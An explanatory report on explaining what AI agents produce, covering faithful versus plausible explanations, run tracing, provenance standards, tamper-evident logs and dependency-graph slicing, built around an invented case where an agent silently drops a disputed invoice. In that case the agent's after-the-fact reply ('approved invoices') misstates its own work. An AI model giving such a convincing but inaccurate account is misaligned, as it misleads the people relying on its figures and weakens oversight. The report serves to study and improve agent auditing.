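# Explaining what an AI agent produced: dependency graphs, summaries and the limits of after-the-fact explanation

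## What it means to explain a value an agent produced

An AI agent is software in which a language model, a program that generates text in response to text, carries out a task by using other programs, for example to search files, query databases or run calculations. Explaining an agent's output means saying how the agent produced a particular result and why the result came out as it did. The result may be a number in a report, an edited file or a decision to refuse a refund.

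People mostly ask for such explanations when something looks wrong, and research has also focused on failures. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Why Behind the Action* that finding the faulty step in a failed run does not explain why agents act as they do, and that accountability requires reasons whether or not the task succeeded. Older explanation methods don't fill this gap. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transparency in Agentic AI* that researchers built most of them for models that turn one input into one prediction, whereas an agent's result depends on a sequence of steps.

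### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then generates either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness executes the call, adds the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a final message. An agent run is one execution of a task, from request to final answer, and its trace is the recorded events of the run.

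A model's context is the text it reads at a given call. In the simplest case, each prompt contains the whole previous prompt plus anything new, so the last call includes everything. But a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in long runs Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, part of which is encrypted. Anthropic describes harnesses that delete old tool outputs, and helper agents that work through tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and return a summary of one or two thousand. A document can therefore appear in a run without reaching the model call that determined the result.

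### An invented example

In an invented case small enough to check by hand, a finance manager asks a company's agent for third-quarter cloud spending in euros. The run has five model calls.

| Model call | New in the context | What the model generates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tool descriptions, the manager's question | A search for third-quarter cloud invoices |
| 2 | Three invoices: $12,000, $9,500, and $8,500 marked "disputed" | A search for emails about the invoices |
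| 3 | An email saying that the $8,500 will be credited | A request for the exchange rate |
| 4 | The rate: 0.92 euros to the dollar | A calculator call with (12,000 + 9,500) × 0.92 |
| 5 | The calculator's output: 19,780 | The final answer: €19,780 |

The arithmetic is correct, but leaving out the third invoice, for $8,500, lowered the total from €27,600 by €7,820, more than a quarter. The omission happened inside model call 4, not in a tool. The call's context contains three invoices, but the expression it generated contains only two. The manager can't tell from the final answer that an invoice is missing.

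### Four questions about €19,780

"Where did this number come from?" can mean at least four things.

An operator, the person or organisation that deploys and supervises the agent, usually wants to know which steps and data produced the figure, as does an auditor who has to reconstruct the run. The explanation is a path through the record. The final answer repeats the calculator's output, the calculator evaluated an expression, and model call 4 generated that expression with the invoices, the email and the rate in its context. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the process view and draw it as a graph in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, their survey of research on agent records. Software can log much of this path during the run. The log can show that model call 4 had the email in its context, but not whether the email affected the expression.

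The manager, who is about to put the number into a budget, has more use for knowing what evidence supports it. That can be checked by comparing the number with the contents of the sources. Two invoices and an exchange rate support the sum of the items included, but the omission needs its own support. Whether the email provides that support depends on what "spending" means. If the manager wants cost net of expected credits, it does. If the company books invoices when they arrive and credits when the supplier issues them, the agent has understated the quarter. Settling this requires no knowledge of language models. Wang and colleagues distinguish support from influence because "a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it", and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Miller (2017) draws a related distinction in *Explanation in Artificial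 Intelligence*, a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology. A justification explains why a decision is good, which may differ from how someone reached it.

Suppose next that the figure sets a team's cloud budget for the following year. The team leader, who never used the agent but has to keep to the budget, will want to know what would have changed the figure. The answer is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened under other conditions. A trivial one is that the same two invoices would come to €19,995 at a rate of 0.93. The interesting ones concern whether the model would have counted the missing invoice without the word "disputed" or without the email. Perhaps either was enough by itself to exclude the invoice. If so, removing only one changes nothing, and someone who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

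Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause, which Miller restates informally, deals with this. A set of events causes an outcome when the events and the outcome both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred if those events had gone differently, and the set contains no unnecessary events. If either the mark or the email would have been enough on its own, the cause under this definition is the pair.

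The remaining question is what happened inside the model. Developers and researchers ask this, and an auditor has reason to ask it when the worry is that a model acted on something its text doesn't show. Answering it requires measurements of the model's internal computation. The text a model generates on its way to an answer is not enough by itself, because such reasoning is, in the words of Wang and colleagues, "an artifact the model emitted, not an observation of the computation". Most users would have no use for an answer at this level, even if someone could supply it.

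Raza and colleagues distinguish between the needs of end users, developers, auditors, regulators and affected third parties. They report that users keep asking why they got a result, how the agent arrived at it, and what it means for them. Even a perfect account of the run would not answer the last question, which concerns what people do with the result.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a result written after the result exists. A person reading the trace, a second model, or the agent itself can write one. When the manager asks the agent "how did you get this?", the harness calls the model again with the earlier exchange in its context, and the reply is newly generated text like any other.

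Suppose the reply is "I added the approved cloud invoices for the quarter and converted the total at 0.92." It is short, specific and easy to believe. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this property plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They write that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome of all.

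They also argue that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations than without them doesn't establish faithfulness either. Their example is an imagined system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, because they would trust the answers that came with sensible-looking ones, but the highlights would not show what the model relied on.

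Miller is more accepting of persuasion, and suggests that when the aim is to win someone's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes serve better than the true cause. That may be defensible when the system is right and the stakes are low. But it serves the finance manager poorly, because the word "approved" removes the one cue that might have led to a check.

An explanation of an agent's output can be faithful to the record of the run, to the model's computation, or to both. Jacovi and Goldberg were writing about a model's predictions, where an explanation can be faithful only to the model's own processing, but an agent's run also leaves a record. An explanation is faithful to the record if it states only what the record contains and omits nothing that matters. It is faithful to the computation if it reflects the process inside the model that produced the output.

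The reply about approved invoices doesn't match the record, because no invoice contains the word "approved" and the reply leaves out the $8,500. A better reply would be: "The total covers invoices of $12,000 and $9,500, converted at 0.92. It leaves out an $8,500 invoice marked disputed, which an email says will be credited." Anyone with the trace can check every clause of this version, so the argument that people can't judge faithfulness doesn't apply here, although deciding what "matters" still takes judgement. If the second sentence were "It leaves out the $8,500 invoice because an email says it will be credited", the facts would be the same, but "because" would add a claim about the computation. That claim may be true, but the trace can't confirm it, since it shows only that the email was in the context.

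In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) study the reasoning text that models write before answering. For an explanation to be faithful to the computation, they ask that it give a correct simplified causal model, not that it describe every internal operation. They set four conditions. The stated reasons must be causally relevant, so that changing one can change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on those reasons and not on something unstated. The explanation must include all the critical causes. And the reasoning must be sound. Soundness differs from the other conditions because an accurate account of a bad inference would fail it, and Barez and colleagues concede that it is not a strict requirement.

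Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will meet a strict standard of faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. Faithfulness to the record is easier to achieve, at least in a run of five model calls.

### Why this figure rather than another

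Even a faithful account can miss what the person wanted to know. Drawing on work in philosophy and psychology, Miller argues that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the alternative. What happened is called the fact, and the alternative they expected is called the foil.

A manager who expected €27,600 needs to hear about the third invoice. One who expected 21,500, having added up the two undisputed invoices in dollars, needs to hear about the exchange rate. A manager comparing the figure with last quarter's needs to know what differed between the quarters, which this trace may not contain. The same number therefore needs a different explanation each time. Contrast also makes explaining easier, because the explainer only has to cite what separates the fact from the foil. But people seldom state the foil,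 and if the explainer guesses "any other number", it has to give the full list of causes again.

This is why handing over the trace rarely counts as explaining. Miller calls extracting and displaying a chain of causes "causal attribution, not (necessarily) an explanation", and he doubts that lay users could interpret such a chain, however well presented. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whom he cites, disagree that every why-question has an implicit foil. They hold that some are about a plain fact and call for the unbroken chain. An auditor who has to reconstruct the run is probably asking one of those.

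An explanation can also answer a contrastive question completely and still be unfaithful to the record. For the manager who expected 21,500, "the total is in euros" is a complete answer, but it leaves out a disputed invoice worth €7,820 that the manager would surely want to know about.

### When people explain their own choices

People also give fluent, honest explanations of themselves that turn out to be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewers brought it up.

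Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons often consult a general theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice, without looking inward at all. In another of their experiments, they gave 152 students an extract from a novel, with or without certain descriptive passages. The passages had no detectable effect on the extract's emotional impact. Yet students who had read them said they heightened it, and students who hadn't read them predicted almost exactly the same effect. A report based on such a theory can still be correct if the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

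Later work has narrowed the claim. Nisbett and Wilson had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then asked how much each attribute had counted. The stated weights correlated with the weights inferred from the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Observers who had seen all the same choices did worse, which suggests that the choosers had some introspective access. But *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments in which people readily justify picking a face that they had rejected. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the philosophical objection that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes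 of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. That may rescue introspection, but it doesn't help someone much if they want to know why an invoice is missing, because they are asking about causes.

None of this is evidence about language models, whose reports could be better or worse than ours, but the same method applies to them. Nisbett and Wilson compared the shoppers' stated reasons with what had influenced their choices, rather than judging how convincing the reasons sounded. If an agent gives the email as its reason, the equivalent test is to run model call 4 again without the email, and also without the word "disputed", which might have been enough on its own.

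## Recording a run so that it can be explained later

Rerunning model call 4 without the email requires a saved copy of the text the model read at that call. The harness assembles this text, sends it to the model and, unless it saves a copy, discards it. The sources also change. The supplier issues the credit and the "disputed" mark disappears, an employee deletes the email, and the exchange-rate service returns a new rate. Anyone who repeats the searches in December gets the data as it stands then, which may differ from what the model read.

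### What to save at each step

For every model call, a usable record contains the exact context, the model's version and settings, and the output. For every tool call, it contains the tool's name, the arguments and the raw output. Each step also needs a link to its parent, meaning the step or run that started it. If the agent keeps a memory between runs, the record needs the version of each item that the agent read, because a later update may overwrite it. In the invented run, the record of model call 4 and the calculator call that followed would look like this:

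| Field | Recorded value | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | The run that began with the manager's question | Steps from simultaneous runs get mixed up |
| Model and settings | Model name, exact version, temperature 1.0 | A rerun may use a different model |
| Context | Full text of the instructions, tool descriptions, question, three invoices, email and rate | Nobody can show that the third invoice was there |
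| Memory items | None | "None" looks the same as "not saved" |
| Model output | A calculator request with (12,000 + 9,500) × 0.92 | The omission can't be placed at this step |
| Tool, arguments, raw output | Calculator; (12,000 + 9,500) × 0.92; 19,780 | A faulty tool looks the same as a faulty request |

The context and the raw tool outputs may differ, so the record should include both. Suppose the harness had cut the email off after its first line to save space. The raw output of the email search would still contain the promised credit, but the context of model call 4 would not. An investigator with only the raw output might blame the email for an omission it couldn't have caused.

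Recording the model's name isn't enough either. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* have separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". They also cover settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the seed, a number that, when reused, makes the same output more likely but not certain.

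### Traces and spans

OpenTelemetry's format comes from monitoring ordinary distributed software, where one request may pass through many programs. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a name, start and end times, attributes and usually a link to a parent span. The spans from one request form a trace.

Anthropic applies this scheme to agents built with its Agent SDK. One span covers each turn of the agent, from receiving a prompt to producing a response, and each model request and tool call in that turn has its own child span. If the agent starts a helper agent, the helper's spans are nested under the tool call that launched it, so an operator can follow the delegation.

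The finance run would produce five model spans and four tool spans, all children of the same parent. They would show the order of the steps and how long each took. But no link would connect the exchange-rate lookup to the calculator's expression, because a parent link shows which operation contained another, not which data an operation used. To find out where 0.92 came from, someone would have to search the recorded text for it.

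The conventions for generative AI are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, where they still had the status "Development", and had made no official release there by 21 August. Anthropic's tracing is in beta, and the company warns that names and attributes may change between releases. An auditor who opens an old trace may therefore need to know which format version it uses.

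Coverage also depends on someone connecting each agent framework to the format. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this as substantial engineering work for every new framework. OpenTelemetry, which published it, has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

### Provenance

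A different tradition starts from the data. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a standard for describing how data came to exist. It has three basic classes. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or generates entities, and an agent is a person or program responsible for an activity. "Agent" has a broader meaning here than in the rest of this report, since the finance manager would count as one too.

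In PROV's terms, the calculator's execution is an activity that used the entity "(12,000 + 9,500) × 0.92" and generated the entity "19,780". Model call 4 is an activity that used a context containing three invoices, an email and a rate, and generated the expression. A reader can follow these links back from the answer to the invoices, but can't do that with the tree of spans. Wang and colleagues note that a flat log often puts a tool call, its arguments and its result in a single record, whereas a provenance graph separates the call from its output and links the two.

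*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds classes for prompts and model calls, which PROV lacks. It treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, tool executions and model invocations as activities, and prompts and responses as entities. A model invocation uses a prompt and a model, whose settings are also stored in the graph, and generates a response attributed to the AI agent. When a tool depends on a model's output, a "was informed by" link connects the two activities. To record this, a developer adds a one-line marker to each tool's code and sends model calls through a wrapper that saves the prompt, response and settings.

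Their case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors collect data as the printer builds a part layer by layer. A physics model predicts the outcome of each possible control decision for the coming layers, and an analysis routine scores the options. An AI agent then prompts GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to choose one. Each decision becomes an input to the next, so one bad choice could affect every later layer, and a print can have thousands of layers.

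Suppose the agent makes a surprising choice at layer 2. A query can trace that decision back to the tool execution that produced it, then to the prompt and response, the scores, the physics model's output, the sensor data and the previous decision. Another query can trace forward to the later decisions that used it. Both queries can cross between model calls and ordinary computing tasks because the graph includes both. A log of only prompts and responses would stop at the scores, so it couldn't show whether they resulted from a faulty sensor.

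Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They ran the queries on a workflow that imitated the planned one, while the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still being developed. They don't report how much overhead recording adds or how often the queries find the true source of an error. One of their queries is for "the reasoning behind the decision" and returns the scores, the physics model's output and the language model's response. These records show what information was available and what the language model wrote, but they may not explain why it made its choice.

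### Traces compared with feature scores

SHAP and LIME, two widely used older explanation methods, score each input feature by its contribution to a prediction. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared such scores with diagnosis from traces.

They first applied the older methods to a suitable task, classifying job advertisements as IT or not. They changed the inputs slightly and checked whether the features kept their ranking. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.86 for a simple statistical model and 0.61 for a small neural network.

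They then collected traces from agents on two benchmarks. One agent handled 50 airline customer-service tasks and another did 33 web research tasks. A separate model, GPT-5, read each trace without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and judged whether the agent had broken any of six rules. The rules included choosing suitable tools, following a plan and keeping track of the task's state.

In the airline runs, losing track of the state was the fault most strongly associated with failure. The judge found it in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. The paper's summary calls this a 49% reduction in the probability of success, which is the relative drop; the absolute drop is 36 percentage points.

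The percentages come from small samples, 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes among the same 50 tasks. The web benchmark results support few conclusions, since only two runs succeeded. Poor tool choice appeared in 48% of the failures there and in neither success. The paper treats this as a decisive fault, but with so few successes the difference could easily be due to chance.

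For the comparison, Chaduvula and colleagues turned each airline run into six yes-or-no values, one per rule, and trained a simple model to predict success from them. They then used SHAP to rank the rules by their influence on the model's predictions. Alignment with the user's intent ranked first and state tracking second. Because the ranking describes all the runs together, it can't locate the fault in any one of them, whereas the judged trace can link a fault to a step.

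The point about averages is fair, but SHAP was explaining the small model here, not the agent. The experiment does not show whether feature scores for a single decision, such as model call 4, would have helped. The diagnosis from traces also depends on the chosen rules. In the finance run the tool was suitable, the call was valid and the arithmetic was right, so a judge with these six rules might have found nothing wrong.

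Chaduvula and colleagues propose a "minimal explanation packet", which contains an explanation, the evidence and context behind it, and some sign of how reliable it is. For the €19,780 total, the explanation could be the two sentences saying which invoices are included and which are left out. The evidence would be the three invoices, the email, the rate and the calculator call. The reliability check could be a recalculation of the sum, plus a note on whether repeated runs also left out the third invoice. The packet makes it harder to pass on a fluent explanation without its support. The paper uses the packet to organise its experiments, which don't test whether it helps a user or an auditor.

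### How much to keep

A packet like this requires the content of each step, which monitoring software often leaves out. OpenTelemetry tells developers of recording software not to save instructions, inputs and outputs by default, but to let users turn saving on. It cites storage costs, regulation and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. Anthropic's Agent SDK exports nothing until an operator enables export, and then it records durations, model names, tool names and token counts, but not the content. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the reference for its programming agent Claude Code, lists separate switches for recording users' prompts, the model's responses and the details of tool calls, all off by default.

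With settings like these, the trace of the finance run would contain nine steps and no amounts. It would show that the agent used a calculator, but not that it had added two invoices instead of three.

Saving every prompt in full stores the same text repeatedly. In the simplest agent loop, each prompt includes everything before it, so 100 model calls that each add 1,000 tokens produce 5.05 million tokens of prompts, of which only 100,000 are new. A harness can instead save each new piece of text once and list which pieces went into each call, as long as it also records every deletion and summary.

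The privacy problem is harder to solve through engineering, because a full trace copies the invoices and the email into another system, which may have different access rights or a different owner. *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026), Digital Matters' guide for web agencies, recommends exporting the text of prompts and responses to a monitoring company only after the client has given written consent.

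OpenTelemetry suggests saving content directly in the spans where volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it, for example before a system goes into production. In production, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the span. The company could then let engineers see the timings but allow only auditors to open the invoices. But if a retention rule deletes the email after a year, the reference will point to nothing, and anyone who asks about the figure later will be unable to check what the email said.

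How detailed the record should be depends on its purpose. Wang and colleagues suggest that records of whole runs are enough for a coarse audit, records of steps for debugging, and records of individual tool arguments for enforcing safety rules. Finding the missing invoice requires a record of the tool arguments.

Even settings that record a lot of detail can leave gaps. If the receiving system is unreachable, Anthropic's software by default keeps the agent running and drops the data without an error message. If something kills the process, any data still in its buffer is lost. Anyone explaining the run then has to infer the missing links, which is less certain than reading them from a direct record.

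### Who holds the log

A single run may be split across different companies' systems. Digital Matters explains that Anthropic offers tracing both from the operator's code and from Anthropic's own servers. Tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, appear only in the server traces, while tools that the operator's software runs through Anthropic's toolkit appear only in the operator's traces. An operator who wants to see all of these tools has to turn on both kinds of tracing, and the spans then join into one trace.

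According to Anthropic, some customers can also send the full trail of a Claude add-in to a collector they run themselves, so they control retention and encryption. This version includes prompts, tool inputs and tool outputs, but it replaces the names of certain connected tools with a generic label.

Whoever holds an ordinary log can usually change it. If the company deleted the word "disputed" from the saved invoice, an outside auditor could not detect the change from the trace. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish traces that software merely logs from those that are tamper-evident or attested.

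A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. One common method stores a hash with each entry, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing the invoice would change every fingerprint that follows. The auditor needs a copy of the latest fingerprint made before the change, since otherwise the company could recalculate the whole chain. An attested log adds a statement, signed by protected hardware or an independent party, about which software produced the record. Neither method can recover an event that the harness didn't record.

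Wang and colleagues reviewed monitoring and provenance systems, including PROV-AGENT, and found that their published descriptions don't report tamper-evidence, signing or attestation. They write that, for now, a trace can be trusted only as far as the party holding it. The survey covers a curated selection of 71 works, and some of the systems may have protections that their descriptions omit, but an auditor can't rely on undocumented protections.

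### What operators can't record

Many commercial models write out their reasoning, also called chain of thought, before they answer. In the finance run, this reasoning might include a sentence about whether to count the disputed invoice, but the operator usually can't save that sentence because the provider doesn't release it. According to Anthropic, its interface never returns the raw chain of thought. Depending on the settings, it returns a summary or no readable text, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that the operator can store but not read. The operator's software sends that copy back unchanged at later steps so that the model can use it.

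Encryption can also interfere with later tests. For some accounts and models, Anthropic returns an error if a request includes an earlier block of reasoning but the messages before that block have changed. Suppose model call 3 produced such a block from input that included the email. To rerun model call 4 without the email, an operator would have to remove the block too. The rerun would then differ from the original in two ways, and either could cause a different total.

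## Building a dependency graph and tracing a value back through it

A dependency graph shows which of the finance run's nine steps relied on which others, so someone can trace €19,780 back through them. The recorded order of the steps doesn't show this.

### Steps and data

Most nodes in the graph that Wang and colleagues define are steps or data, which correspond to PROV's activities and entities. A step, such as a tool call, has an actor, a start and an end. Data, such as an invoice or the final answer, has content that someone could compare with other content. A few other nodes represent the people and programs responsible for the steps.

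The graph is G = (V, E, τ, λ, α), where V is the set of nodes and E is the set of directed edges. The function τ gives each node a type, λ gives each edge a relation, and α adds attributes such as timestamps. Two nodes can have several edges between them, since an email may both influence a step and justify it.

### Nine relations

Wang and colleagues use nine relations in four families. The last column shows how each kind of edge can enter the graph. The harness records instrumented edges during the run, a person or a model adds inferred edges afterwards, and the agent asserts declared edges.

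| Family | Relation | It holds when | In the finance run | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support | One item's content, taken as true, gives good enough grounds for a claim or an action | The two undisputed invoices and the rate support "these two invoices come to €19,780" | Inferred or declared |
| Semantic support | Contradict | Two items can't both be true of the same moment | A stored note saying "no open disputes" would contradict the third invoice | Inferred or declared |
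| Semantic support | Invalidate | A later item with at least as much authority makes a claim, memory or planned step unusable | A notice withdrawing the credit would invalidate an answer that counts on it | Inferred or declared |
| Content derivation | Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | The expression takes 12,000 from the first invoice | Inferred or declared |
| Causal dependence | Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | The "disputed" mark may have caused the email search | Instrumented or inferred |
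| Causal dependence | Depend on | A step would have gone differently without something | Without the email, model call 4 might have added three invoices | Inferred |
| Procedural dependence | Use | The harness supplied an item to a step | Model call 4 read all three invoices | Instrumented |
| Procedural dependence | Generate | A step produced an item | The calculator produced 19,780 | Instrumented |
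| Procedural dependence | Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | A corrected answer would replace €19,780 | Instrumented or inferred |

Each family needs a different kind of evidence. To judge support, someone reads the two items and decides whether one gives grounds for the other, using a threshold set in advance. To judge derivation, they ask whether one item's content came from the other's. To establish causal dependence, they usually have to remove the source and rerun the step, although the harness can log a trigger directly if it starts the step itself, for example by retrying after an error. The log is enough to establish use and generation.

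A step can use ten documents and depend on only one, so the use edges set an upper limit on which items the step depended on. The nine relations don't include time order because timestamps already record it, and because one step coming straight after another doesn't show that either needed the other.

Wang and colleagues mention two candidates for a tenth relation, one linking an action to the policy that permitted it and one for responsibility when agents delegate work to each other.

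### Influence without support

A graph can distinguish influence from support by using a different kind of arrow for each. Suppose the model left out the third invoice only because it was marked "disputed". Model call 4 then depends on that invoice, but the mark doesn't support the total, because a company can dispute an invoice and still owe the money. If the graph had only one kind of arrow, an auditor might mistake the influence for support.

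One item can also support another without influencing it. A bank statement that the agent never opened might show that the company paid the first two invoices. The statement would still support those amounts, because support depends only on what the two items contain.

A claim can derive from sources that don't support it. Take the sentence "Third-quarter invoices total €19,780." Its content comes from the invoices, and a reader who looks up 12,000 and 9,500 will find both. But the invoices don't support the sentence, because there are three of them and the total includes only two. Errors like this are hard to spot because every number used has a real source.

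A support edge also does not show that anything is true, because the test takes the source's content as given. A forged invoice supports a total as well as a real one does, until someone finds evidence against it.

The origin of an edge matters for the same reason. The harness can log that model call 4 used the email. An auditor can judge that the email supports leaving out the invoice. The agent can declare that it left the invoice out because of the email. Only the log entry is a direct record. Wang and colleagues consider declared edges the weakest, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions.

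### Letting the model write a program

Ordinary software can supply reliable edges if it produces the result itself. The model writes a program for the task, and the interpreter that runs it records which earlier values went into each new one. CaMeL, a security system, tracks data this way to follow untrusted content through an agent's run.

*AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) uses the same combination to link the text of scientific articles to data. A language model looks for phrases that it could compute from a table, such as an average or "better than". It then writes an expression for each phrase in Fluid, a programming language that tracks where values come from. The system runs the expression and, if the result doesn't match the phrase, returns the error to the model for another attempt. Once an expression is in place,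 a reader can hover over the phrase to highlight the table cells behind it. The model chooses the expression, but the links come from running it, so they don't rely on the model's account of what it did.

In the finance run, the model could write a program that adds up every invoice not marked "disputed" and multiplies the total by the rate. Anyone reading the program could then see the exclusion rule and object to it. But if the model selects the invoices itself and then writes (12,000 + 9,500) × 0.92, the interpreter receives three constants and the selection is as hidden as before.

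Some steps can't be written as ordinary code. Deciding whether an email promises a credit, for example, still takes a model call, and the interpreter can record only that call's input and output.

### Rebuilding the links from a log

Most agents don't work this way, and what they leave behind is a log. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, describe a prototype that reconstructs a graph from such a log, without any change to the agent. Its nodes are tool calls and data, and its main rule is

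e_j → a_i if K(e_j) ∩ refs(args_i) ≠ ∅ and j < i.

Here e_j is an item that tool call j produced, and K(e_j) is its set of keys, the strings that identify it, such as a file name, a storage number or a web address. The set refs(args_i) contains the references in the arguments of a later call, a_i. If the two sets overlap, the graph gets an edge from the item to the later call. For example, if the invoice search returned a file called "INV-311.pdf" and a later call opened it, the rule would link the file to that call, however many steps lay between the search and the call.

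AgentTrails also looks for weaker signs of a connection, such as shared values, search terms and column names, and stores these as candidate links. A language model then proposes changes to the draft graph, and the software accepts only those that refer to existing nodes, follow chronological order and keep calls and data separate. These checks catch malformed edges, but a false edge, such as one from the email to the exchange-rate lookup, would still pass. AgentTrails keeps exact links, candidates and the model's changes distinguishable, so a cautious reader can use only the exact links.

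Other systems give the language model a larger role. In *AgentGraph*, by Wu, Cho and colleagues, a model extracts the whole graph from the log and attaches the relevant log lines to each node and edge. A reader can use those lines to check that the email and the calculator call exist, but may still have to judge whether one affected the other.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses inferred edges to diagnose failed runs. A model labels pairs of suspicious steps with labels such as "no influence", if the later step used nothing from the earlier one, or "dead end", if nothing afterwards used a step's output. The system then drops steps whose effects apparently never reached the answer. This makes a long trace manageable, but one wrong "no influence" label can remove the real cause from the search.

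### Counting the whole context as input

Matching works best for tool calls, whose arguments often repeat an identifier or a number. A model call can rely on something without repeating any of it, so the cautious alternative is to treat everything in the model's context as an input to whatever it generated. This requires no guesswork, since a good trace already contains the context of every call, and it includes everything the model read.

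*CausalFlow* (2026), a method for repairing failed runs, goes further and models a trace as a chain in which each step depends on all the steps before it. A trace of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 possible edges, which is 36 for the nine-step finance run and 780 for a 40-step run.

Its software logs a narrower set of links. A tool's response depends on the tool call, and a reasoning step depends on the previous reasoning step and any observations it refers to. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the model acted on the email without mentioning it, the graph would lack that edge.

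The graph also has fewer edges when the harness has deleted or summarised earlier material. If a helper agent read 20 documents and passed on a summary, the path from the documents to the answer runs through the summary.

### Slicing backwards

Programmers had a version of this problem long before AI agents. When a program prints a wrong value, they want to see only the instructions that affected it. A static slice contains every instruction that could affect the value for some input. *Dynamic Program Slicing* (Korel and Laski, 1988) proposed a slice for one execution. This slice is a part of the program that runs on its own and, for the same input, gives the chosen variable the same value as the full program.

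Their method uses two main kinds of dependence. One instruction has a data dependence on another if it uses a value that the other was the last to assign. It has a control dependence on a test, such as an "if", that decided whether it would run. The slice grows backwards from the chosen value:

1. Take the instructions that last assigned the value, and any tests that decided whether the program would reach the point of interest.
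2. Add every earlier instruction on which those depend.
3. Do the same for the newly added instructions, and stop when a round adds nothing.

An extra rule adds the other executions of any repeated instruction, so that the result still runs as a program. The procedure always ends because the execution has a finite number of steps. On an agent's dependency graph, the basic search finds the backward slice, which contains every step and item with a path to the chosen value.

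Agrawal and Horgan (1990), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, showed that the graph has to separate repeated executions of the same instruction. In their example, a loop handles negative numbers in one branch and other numbers in a second. If the first input is −4 and the second is 3, the second result depends only on the second branch, but a graph with one node per instruction puts both branches in that result's slice. A dynamic dependence graph avoids this by giving each execution of an instruction its own node, though it grows with the length of the execution. Likewise, if an agent calls the same search tool 12 times, the graph needs 12 nodes for those calls, or a value from one search will seem to depend on the others.

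Fluid builds such a graph while a program runs. Bond, Pake and colleagues (2026) use it for "literate execution", which attaches explanatory notes to values in a running program instead of to its source code. In one example, a reader clicks on a cell in the result of an image-processing calculation. The system follows the graph back, highlights the input cells that contributed, and displays the intermediate values that the author annotated, with their notes. A finance program built like this could show the subtotal of $21,500 with the note "excludes invoices in dispute".

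A programmer can check a slice in Korel and Laski's sense by running it and seeing whether the value stays the same. A slice of an agent's run isn't guaranteed to reproduce the value, because the model might generate a different expression in model call 4 if everything outside the slice were removed from its context.

### Two slices of €19,780

A slice's usefulness depends on the graph's edges. Suppose an investigator links two items whenever the same number appears in both. The €19,780 in the final answer matches the calculator's output, and the 12,000, 9,500 and 0.92 in the calculator's input match two invoices and the exchange-rate lookup. The slice is short and correct, and it accounts for all the arithmetic.

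But it doesn't contain the email or the "disputed" mark. The model left 8,500 out of the expression, and neither the email nor the mark supplied any of the values that are in it. Matching can only trace numbers that appear in the expression, so it can't trace an omission.

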